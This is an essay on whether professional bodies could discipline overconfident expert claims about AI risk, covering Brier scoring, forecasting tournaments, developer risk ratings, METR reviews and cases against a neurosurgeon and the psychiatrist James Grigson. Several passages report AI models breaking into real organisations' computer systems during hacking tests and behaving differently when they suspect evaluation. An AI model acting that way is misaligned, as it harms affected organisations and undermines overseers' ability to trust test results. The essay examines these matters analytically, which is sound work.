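# Can Professional Bodies Discipline Overconfident Expert Claims About AI Risk and Safety?

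## What professional discipline is, and what makes a claim overconfident

Professional discipline is the process by which an occupation's own association, or a board empowered by the state, investigates practitioners who may have broken its rules and penalises those it finds at fault. The penalties, or sanctions, range from a private reprimand to loss of the legal right to practise. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have been subject to such systems for generations, but most people who make expert claims about the risks of artificial intelligence have not. These people include forecasters who estimate the chance of a catastrophe, evaluators who test AI models for dangerous abilities, and auditors who check what AI developers say about their own conduct. Until 2026 no association or board could admit any of them to practice or remove them from it.

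Suppose an evaluator tells a government that a new model is "safe", and within months someone carries out a serious attack with its help. Or suppose a well-known researcher says that human extinction by 2035 is close to certain, governments make costly decisions based on that claim, and the extinction doesn't happen. Both experts were wrong. Their employers might dismiss them, and journalists might stop calling them. A court could act only if they had committed a legal wrong, and being mistaken usually isn't one. A professional body could judge the claim itself, but only if it had something to take away from the expert and some way of telling bad luck from overconfidence. A claim is overconfident when it is stated with more certainty than the speaker's record or evidence supports.

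### What a professional body can take away

Professional bodies and governments have five main tools, listed here roughly in order of force.

| Tool | What it is | What the expert can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Rules that members accept when they join an association | Good standing, then membership |
| Certification | A credential showing that a person met a standard, usually voluntary | The credential and the right to advertise it |
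| Accreditation | Formal recognition that an organisation, such as a laboratory or audit firm, is competent to do certain work | The organisation's recognised status, and any contracts that depend on it |
| Registration | Entry on an official list, often compulsory but seldom with a test of competence | The entry, and the right to work where the law requires one |
| Licence | Legal permission without which a person may not do certain work | The right to do the work at all |

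The table's order is debatable. The State of Oklahoma ranks registration below government certification, since a register may require little more than a name. The table ranks it higher because someone struck off a compulsory register can no longer do the work, while a person who loses a voluntary certificate can. Labels can also mislead. Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review, or OPLR (2025), warns that some registration schemes demand qualifications and that some "licences" are voluntary in practice. A Mississippi statute, in PocketLaw's *Section 73-47-5 Definitions*, gives a clearer test, which is whether it is illegal to do the work for pay without a licence. OPLR reserves licences for work with high potential for harm, because strict entry rules can reduce the supply of practitioners and raise prices, to the benefit of existing practitioners.

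For many AI researchers, the nearest thing to a disciplinary body is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society. Under its enforcement procedures as they stood in 2022, ACM could act only against members. It could send them a letter of admonishment, bar them from its conferences or publications, suspend them or expel them. If a member contested the case before the full Council, three-fourths of all Council members had to agree. Complaints normally had to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation, although the committee chair could accept late ones. For a forecast about the 2030s, that deadline would usually pass before anyone could check whether the forecast was right. The proceedings were confidential, and ACM could choose whether to announce the outcome to its members. The society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, has acknowledged that some people in the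 field want ACM to be more forthcoming about its findings.

Being expelled from such a society is very different from losing a licence. In the 1990s Donald Austin, a neurosurgeon, testified for a patient whose vocal cord had been paralysed by a neck operation. Austin told the court that most neurosurgeons would agree that only carelessness could have caused the injury. The jury sided with the surgeon who had operated, who then complained to the American Association of Neurological Surgeons (AANS), a voluntary body to which both men belonged. In 1997 the AANS suspended Austin for six months. Austin sued and lost. In *Austin v. American Association of Neurological Surgeons*, Judge Richard Posner (2001) pointed out that nobody needs to belong to the AANS to practise neurosurgery. Austin still operated and testified, but his income from testifying fell to 35% of its former level of more than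 $220,000 a year.

So a voluntary body can hurt an expert through the market, because the lawyers who hire witnesses cared about the suspension. The same penalty would do little harm to an AI forecaster whose employer and readers never ask about membership.

Courts leave these associations considerable freedom. The Petrie-Flom Center (2016), a health law centre at Harvard, complained after a later case against the AANS that members who face discipline over testimony get only basic due process, meaning notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. At the time of Austin's case, every complaint about testimony that the AANS had received concerned a witness for a patient. Posner saw nothing improper in this, because a surgeon whom a colleague has called negligent in open court has a grievance, while the patient's expert has not been harmed by the other side's witness. Even so, Epstein's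 *The American Association of Neurological Surgeons (AANS) suspends surgeon*, a first-hand account of one such proceeding, raises the concern that the association's policies deter surgeons from testifying for patients. A body for AI experts that waited for complaints could similarly end up acting more often against overconfident alarms than against overconfident reassurance. A developer that loses business to an alarm knows about the loss and has lawyers, while members of the public who rely on reassurance may not find out that it was overconfident until much later, if at all.

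### Measuring overconfidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. If a person is well calibrated, about 90% of the claims they make with 90% confidence should turn out true. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes checking this by gathering all the questions to which the forecaster gave a probability close to some value and counting how many came out "yes". A claim that something is "safe" cannot be checked this way until someone attaches a probability, a definition of harm and a date.

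The usual way to put a number on a whole record is the Brier score, after the US Weather Bureau meteorologist who proposed it. For yes/no claims it is

B = the mean of (p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. (The original formula in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds the "yes" and "no" terms together, so it runs from 0 to 2.) Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score for stating p works out as (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is, in Brier's words, "fooling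 nobody but himself". The forecasters of the day needed telling. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only about half the time when they had put the chance at 80% or more.

If an expert makes 20 claims at 95% confidence and 16 prove true, each success adds 0.0025 (0.05²) and each failure adds 0.9025 (0.95²). The total is 3.65, so the Brier score is 0.1825. Someone who is right 95% of the time at that level of confidence would expect 0.0475. Saying 80% each time would have improved the expert's score to 0.16. The record therefore meets both formal definitions of overconfidence in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), because the expert did worse than the stated probabilities implied and would have done better by moving every forecast toward the middle.

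A calibrated speaker could do this badly through bad luck, but only about one time in 60. If each of the 20 claims had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of no failures would be 35.8%, of one 37.7%, of two 18.9% and of three 6.0%, which leaves about 1.6% for four or more.

A tribunal should be a little careful with that figure, which is the probability that a calibrated expert would have a record this poor, not the probability that this expert is calibrated. A body that screened 1,000 perfectly calibrated speakers would find about 16 with such records. The complainant may also have picked the 20 claims, leaving out a hundred that came true. And the calculation treats the claims as independent, when one mistaken assumption about how AI models behave could make four of them wrong.

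*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes the same pattern on a larger scale. An AI model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry and analysis, and then tried to resolve them. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have received for estimating 50% every time. If the model's estimates had been accurate and the outcomes independent, the probability of a result this poor would have been about 1 in 10²⁴. (The outcomes were not quite independent, since single arguments settled two or three linked problems.) The estimates were still somewhat informative, because a problem the model solved had a higher estimate than one it did not solve about 71% of the time.

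Conversely, a forecaster facing a series of unlikely events can appear well calibrated by quoting the historical average every time, without showing which events are more likely. For that reason, *Calibeating* (2022) recommends judging experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. The score splits into a part for miscalibration and a part for how well the forecaster sorts likely cases from unlikely ones. For the expert with 20 claims, these parts are 0.0225 and 0.16, and a charge of overconfidence concerns only the first.

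### Rare events and events that happen once

Twenty claims sufficed there because the gap between 95% and 80% is wide. Many of the claims that matter about AI concern small probabilities, where the gaps are narrow. Suppose a forecaster keeps assigning 10% to various harms and the true rate is 5%. A body wants a test that wrongly flags a calibrated forecaster no more than 5% of the time and catches this one 80% of the time. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards agency, gives

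N ≥ [(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) / 0.05]² ≈ 183

or about 20 more with the correction that the handbook recommends. So the body needs roughly 180 resolved forecasts. At ten a year, that is 18 years of work by one person. For the opposite fault, saying 5% when the truth is 10%, the formula gives about 150, so false reassurance is slightly easier to catch, though not by enough to help anyone.

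Comparing forecasts takes more observations when the events are rarer. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examines how well scoring methods can distinguish between forecasts when the true probability is 0.001, using between 2,000 and 20,000 observations. Seismologists can get that many observations by dividing a region into many small cells, but no comparable data exist for AI catastrophes.

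Extinction is the extreme case, because if it happens, no one is left to score the forecasts. If it has not happened by the deadline, that does not show a forecast of 10% was wrong, since nine in ten such forecasts should end that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for the arrival of AI that matches people at most economically valuable work, because it is a one-time event and there are no resolved forecasts to check. A good record on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a forecasting tournament that tried a substitute. It asked participants to predict each other's answers about long-run risks and scored those predictions. That method rewards understanding what other people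 think, which may or may not go with being right about extinction.

Overconfidence is easier to detect in extreme forecasts, because a single failure is real evidence of it. When a calibrated speaker gives an event a 99% chance of happening by a set date, it fails to happen only one time in a hundred. An event given a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, so its absence is not evidence of overconfidence. A researcher who was nearly sure of extinction by 2035 can be held to that claim in 2036, as can an evaluator who put the chance of serious harm at one in a thousand, but governments will already have acted on what they said.

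### What a tribunal could charge

A tribunal has to identify the expert's fault, because no profession treats being wrong as an offence in itself. Four different faults can lead to the same bad claim.

Lying means saying what one does not believe, so proving it depends on private records. The Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind* (2026), which gives American universities guidance on research misconduct, suggests looking at emails from the time, file metadata and successive drafts. If an evaluator told a client that a model passed but wrote to a colleague that the tests were hopeless, the message to the colleague would be evidence that the evaluator lied.

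Incompetence means lacking the skill the work requires, or failing to use it. Other practitioners can judge this from the work itself, without waiting to see whether anything goes wrong. For example, they can check whether an evaluator tested the wrong version of a model.

Even a very able person can be at fault for speaking outside their expertise. Austin had performed only 25 to 30 operations of the relevant kind in more than 30 years, while the surgeon on trial had performed 700. The limits of expertise are harder to define in AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, cautions that its respondents are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Skilled generalist forecasters usually lack the technical knowledge. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should count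 for more. Without agreement on who counts as an expert in AI risk, a tribunal would struggle to find that someone had spoken outside their expertise.

The last of the four is honest overstatement, in which the speaker believes the claim, knows the subject, and has done the work, but states the conclusion more strongly than the evidence allows. James Grigson, the Texas psychiatrist who assured juries that defendants would be violent again, may have believed what he said. Honest overstatement is the hardest of the four to prove, partly because it lacks the usual evidence of guilt, such as an email that contradicts the public statement.

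The law often deliberately protects honest speakers. American rules on federally funded health research define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and the Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) says that honest error and differences of opinion fall outside the definition. An inflated conclusion drawn from genuine data does not qualify either. Even for conduct that does qualify, a finding of recklessness requires more than a departure from accepted practice, because the researcher must have known of the risk and been indifferent to it. Securities law treats opinions similarly. In *Omnicare*, a case about what companies tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact because events later prove it wrong. According to a law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers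 District Council* (2015), a speaker is liable only if they did not sincerely hold the opinion or left out facts about its basis that would have changed how a reasonable investor understood it.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* applies the same idea to AI. It forbids frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. It exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", which legislators added by amendment, according to a California Assembly analysis. A sincere statement with no reasonable basis is therefore not exempt. But someone still has to show what a reasonable person would have said, and no accepted table converts test results into a permitted degree of confidence.

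Austin's case suggests a way around this problem. Posner described the testimony as irresponsible "as distinct from knowingly false", and upheld the suspension without any finding that Austin had lied. The AANS did not have to prove how confident Austin should have been. He had made a claim about what most neurosurgeons believed without asking any of them, and the two articles he relied on did not support him. The association's code already required members to identify personal opinions that other neurosurgeons do not generally accept. A similar code for AI experts could require them to state what a conclusion rests on, how their earlier forecasts turned out and how many of their colleagues disagree. An expert who left those things out would break the rule immediately, so a tribunal could establish the breach without checking 180 outcomes.

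## Expert claims about AI risk and how they have fared

Expert claims about AI risk are of three main kinds, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Kind of claim | Who makes it | How they express certainty | Whether anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range forecast | Researchers, professional forecasters, executives | A percentage and a date | Only after years or decades, and for extinction never |
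| Risk rating | The company that built the model | Words such as "low" or "very unlikely" | Outsiders can examine the reasoning if the company shows them the evidence |
| Outside finding | Testing organisations and reviewers | Test scores, with a judgement such as "we think it's unlikely" | Others can repeat the tests if they have access to the model, but the judgement is harder to check |

### The forecasting tournament

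The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest attempt to collect long-range forecasts, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, argued in teams and revised their numbers. The institute offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

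The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. Longterm Wiki's entry *Forecasting Research Institute* puts the median forecasts of extinction caused by AI at 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, an eightfold gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group materially changed the other's views over months of discussion, although both had a financial incentive to do so.

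Both sets of numbers should be treated with caution. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half the experts dropped out before the end. The wording of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey, the institute asked some members of the public for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, and their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees, discussing the announcement online, expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, who had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would exceed the disagreement between the two groups.

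By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those were about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated this progress, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
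| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are scored as forecasts on four yes/no claims, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But four related questions are a small sample, and the misses were probably not independent. By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did.

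The two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the resolved questions had close to zero correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. The superforecasters' larger errors on AI progress therefore give little reason to discount their lower estimates of AI risk. A professional body could require forecasters to publish their short-range records, as the code suggested above would, and readers would learn something about their skill but very little about whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate for extinction.

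### What experts have forecast since

The institute now runs a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in summer 2025 and puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public each month. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came about one year into the 15 years that the forecast covered. That does not make the forecast a mistake, since it rated the outcome more likely than not.

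A forecast about software tasks fared similarly. In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the length of the tasks AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Panellists had already raised their estimates of AI's likely importance since the previous summer, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

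The next survey, in May and June, asked about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. Each forecast applies only if its condition is met, so at most one can be scored. The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought this 62% likely by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. That question could be resolved within a few years, so it is more useful for holding forecasters to account.

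Even a forecast with a date needs a careful definition of the event it predicts. The panel's experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The institute decided that the order did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

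### A risk claim that researchers tested

Since 2025, AI developers have warned that their models might help amateurs make biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer rule this out for people with basic technical training, and it added safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI took a similar position on its ChatGPT agent that July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice that kind of help. In an Anthropic trial, people who used Opus 4 to help write plans for acquiring a weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who wrote plans without it. But writing a plan is very different from doing laboratory work such as growing cells.

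*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory experiment from the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals by those filters cannot explain the result. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

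Access to the models made no significant difference. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values ranged from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

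Few people in either group finished, so the trial could have missed quite a large effect. With about 76 people in each group and a 6.6% success rate without AI, the success rate with AI would have needed to be roughly 22% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, but the models may still have given novices a modest advantage.

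The trial didn't really show that the developers had been overconfident, because they had said only that they couldn't exclude the danger, and a trial of this size couldn't exclude it either. Such a statement is very hard to prove wrong, so a company could repeat it for years without being held accountable unless it also said what evidence would change its mind.

Anthropic's language has since become firmer. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, the company judged that the model "could meaningfully help" someone with basic training make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. A laboratory trial could test the first judgement, but Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't, because its participants used models more than a year older. The trial also doesn't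 cover trained scientists or people working in groups.

For Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, Anthropic relied partly on an exercise in which scientists wrote research reports with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card by a writer who reviews most major AI releases, quotes the results. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but he wanted to know what score would have crossed it and doubted that this method would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

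### What "low" risk means

Anthropic also gave a "low" rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5.2, meaning behaviour that goes against its developer's intentions. It had rated this risk "very low" for earlier models until that summer, when it raised the rating after finding that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside firm had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet, and the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation.

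Anthropic's first search for these incidents was incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 records and found three cases, but missed a batch of records. It found a fourth case in August while preparing files for an outside reviewer. A much wider scan, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's assessment, Anthropic also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that one of its filters had had a gap for eleven months. Nobody disciplined Anthropic for its earlier ratings, which it corrected itself after finding the evidence.

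Anthropic builds these ratings out of many smaller judgements, which it also expresses in words. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, it argues that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that if it did exist, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 80%, the chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.2%. If another takes them to mean 10% and 60%, the chance is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. Both readers accept the whole argument, but their answers differ by a factor of 20, which is more than the gap between the experts and superforecasters on AI extinction.

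A more specific doubt about the Mythos 5.2 rating is that the model often suspects it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic found signs of such awareness influencing the model's choices in 43% of its behavioural test records, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic looks for these signs in the model's internal workings as well as its writing, and acknowledges that the result lowers its confidence. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without one, it is hard to judge how reassuring a good test result is. Mowshowitz accepted the "low" rating only tentatively.

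### Where outside reviewers disagreed

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. It has usually accepted the company's conclusion but criticized the argument for it.

The clearest example is Anthropic's report of February 2026, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the evidence in the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of people who used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based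 on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

This case would be awkward for a tribunal because Anthropic's claim was apparently right, even though by METR's account the company had stated it more firmly than its published evidence allowed. That fits the definition of overconfidence used here. No later event would have exposed the problem, and a reviewer had to read the argument closely to find it.

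Reviewers can rely on weak evidence too. In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It thought several supporting claims were weak, and worried that the model's awareness of being tested had distorted the results. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But the fourth hacking case, which Anthropic found in August, dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in a test, not in public use, so it does not contradict what METR wrote, but the absence of known incidents is weak evidence until someone has searched for them properly.

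In November, the disagreement was about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report, in which Anthropic assessed how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's text. Publicly, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was a factor of just under 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. The public statement therefore matched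 Anthropic's best guess but left out its uncertainty. This looks like the honest overstatement described earlier, and a rule requiring experts to disclose their uncertainty would apply to it.

The public could not have checked this without METR, and can only partly check METR's own work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the cuts. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement. It wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Working unpaid removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

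METR's wording is fairly cautious. It said it was "uncertain" about Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. After testing the earlier Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, METR admitted that the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. If METR had reported only that the model failed some of the tasks, its report would have been accurate but more reassuring.

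### Whether extinction probabilities are worth having

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on numbers like those from the tournament. In their view, forecasters cannot estimate the risk of extinction from AI the way an insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier journeys, because there is no comparable set of past extinctions caused by AI. Nor can they calculate it the way astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, because nobody has a theory of that kind for AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think putting a percentage on it makes it look more solid than it is.

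Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their AI risk estimates are reliable, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate tiny risks. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million adds only about 0.0001 to their Brier score each time the event doesn't happen. But a government that used this forecast to decide how much to spend on prevention would be overestimating the risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates.

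The usual reply is that people who won't give a number still have a view about how likely the event is, and act on it. The blogger Scott Alexander had made the general case a few months earlier in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). If someone calls an event "unlikely", a listener will reasonably want to know whether that means one chance in five or one in a thousand. A government that ignores extinction risk because the estimates are unreliable is in practice treating the risk as too small to matter.

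American intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when they warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant odds of about 65%. He recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase gave figures from 20% to 80% when he asked what odds they had meant.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that the numbers are unreliable. The tournament showed no link between short-range accuracy and views on extinction, and the public's answers shifted a million-fold with the wording. But that doesn't mean experts should stop giving estimates. A minister can give a 3% estimate very little weight and still learn from it what the expert believes. And if a professional body accepted complaints about "10%" but never about "a serious risk", most experts would choose the vaguer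 phrase, and their claims would become harder to check.

### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters show that experts can become well calibrated without the threat of losing a licence. American forecasters don't need one, although the American Meteorological Society offers voluntary certification. The US Weather Bureau began giving the public percentage chances of rain nationwide in 1965. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), examined thousands of rain forecasts made in Chicago over four years. At nearly every stated probability, it rained about as often as the forecasters had said it would. The forecasters Brier studied a generation earlier had been far too sure of rain.

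Those were different people working with different tools, so better weather science might explain some of the improvement. A Dutch experiment gives more direct evidence about feedback. Forecasters at Zierikzee spent a year giving probabilities for wind, visibility and rain, and tended to set them too high. Murphy and Harald Daan reported in 1984 that the forecasters were better calibrated in the second year, after researchers had shown them their results.

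Feedback doesn't help much if the forecaster has a reason to ignore it. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reported that when the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Its forecasters could check their forecasts against the next day's weather just as easily as the government's weather service could. But viewers mind unexpected rain more than an unexpected dry day, so the channel had a reason to exaggerate small chances of rain.

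Experts could get feedback on some claims about AI almost as quickly. An evaluator could state the probability that users will find a serious way around a model's safeguards within 90 days, or that the model will pass a particular test by the end of the year, and later publish the outcome. A few dozen such claims a year would reveal gross overconfidence fairly soon. But an AI developer that chooses its own evaluators may prefer reassuring ones, much as the Weather Channel's viewers preferred forecasts that erred toward rain.

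## Psychiatry: the expulsion of James Grigson and the Goldwater rule

Texas prosecutors also had a reason to prefer experts who sounded certain, because to obtain a death sentence they had to persuade a jury that the defendant would be violent again. Their best-known witness was James Grigson, a Dallas psychiatrist whom reporters called "Dr. Death". In 1995 the American Psychiatric Association (APA), a voluntary society, expelled him, partly for claiming to be 100% certain of his predictions. His case is an unusually direct example of a professional body punishing an expert for how confident a prediction was. The APA also has a broader rule, named after the politician Barry Goldwater, that forbids members to give professional opinions on public figures they have not examined.

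### Predicting violence for Texas juries

The Texas legislature rewrote the state's death penalty law in 1973. Under the new law, jurors who had convicted someone of capital murder had to decide whether there was "a probability" that the defendant would commit violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. They could not impose a death sentence unless they answered yes, and the prosecution had to prove this beyond reasonable doubt. In *Deadly Speculation* (2004), Texas Defender Service quotes Craig Washington, then a member of the Texas House, recalling that legislators thought up the question "on the spur of the moment" in a committee.

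The question was a poor basis for a forecast. The forensic psychiatrist Kenneth Dekleva pointed out in *Psychiatric Expertise in the Sentencing Phase of Capital Murder Cases* (2001) that the law did not define which violence counted or the period in which it had to happen. If a psychiatrist simply answered yes, nobody could score the prediction as right or wrong.

Psychiatrists often answered without meeting the defendant. The prosecutor would describe a hypothetical person whose crime and history matched the defendant's and ask whether such a person would be dangerous. According to Texas Defender Service, these descriptions left out anything favourable. The method became more useful to prosecutors in 1981, when the Supreme Court restricted testimony based on examining the defendant in *Estelle v. Smith*, another of Grigson's cases. Grigson had examined the defendant before trial without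 warning him that his answers could be used at sentencing, and the Court held that this violated the defendant's right not to incriminate himself.

### Barefoot v. Estelle

In 1978 a jury in Bell County, Texas, convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Barefoot had four earlier convictions for nonviolent drug and firearms offences, and had escaped from a jail in New Mexico, where he faced charges of sexual offences against a minor. At the sentencing hearing the state called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and Grigson. Neither had examined Barefoot or asked to.

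Holbrook testified that there was "a probability" of further violence, which was the wording of the law. But Grigson placed Barefoot "above ten" on a ten-point scale of sociopaths and put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute", even if Barefoot stayed in prison. The jury took an hour to reach the answers that required a death sentence.

Barefoot's lawyer had asked both psychiatrists about studies showing that such predictions were unreliable. Grigson replied that only a small minority of psychiatrists accepted those conclusions, and that the APA did not. But when the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the APA told the Court in a brief that the unreliability of long-term predictions was "an established fact within the profession", and that its best estimate was that two out of three predictions of long-term violence were wrong.

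In other words, for every three people whom psychiatrists expected to be violent, about two were not. If that figure applied to capital defendants, a psychiatrist who said 100% every time would have a Brier score of about 0.67, while one who said 33% every time would score 0.22. But the figure may not have applied to them, because some of the best research behind it concerned people in institutions who had a mental illness and a history of violence.

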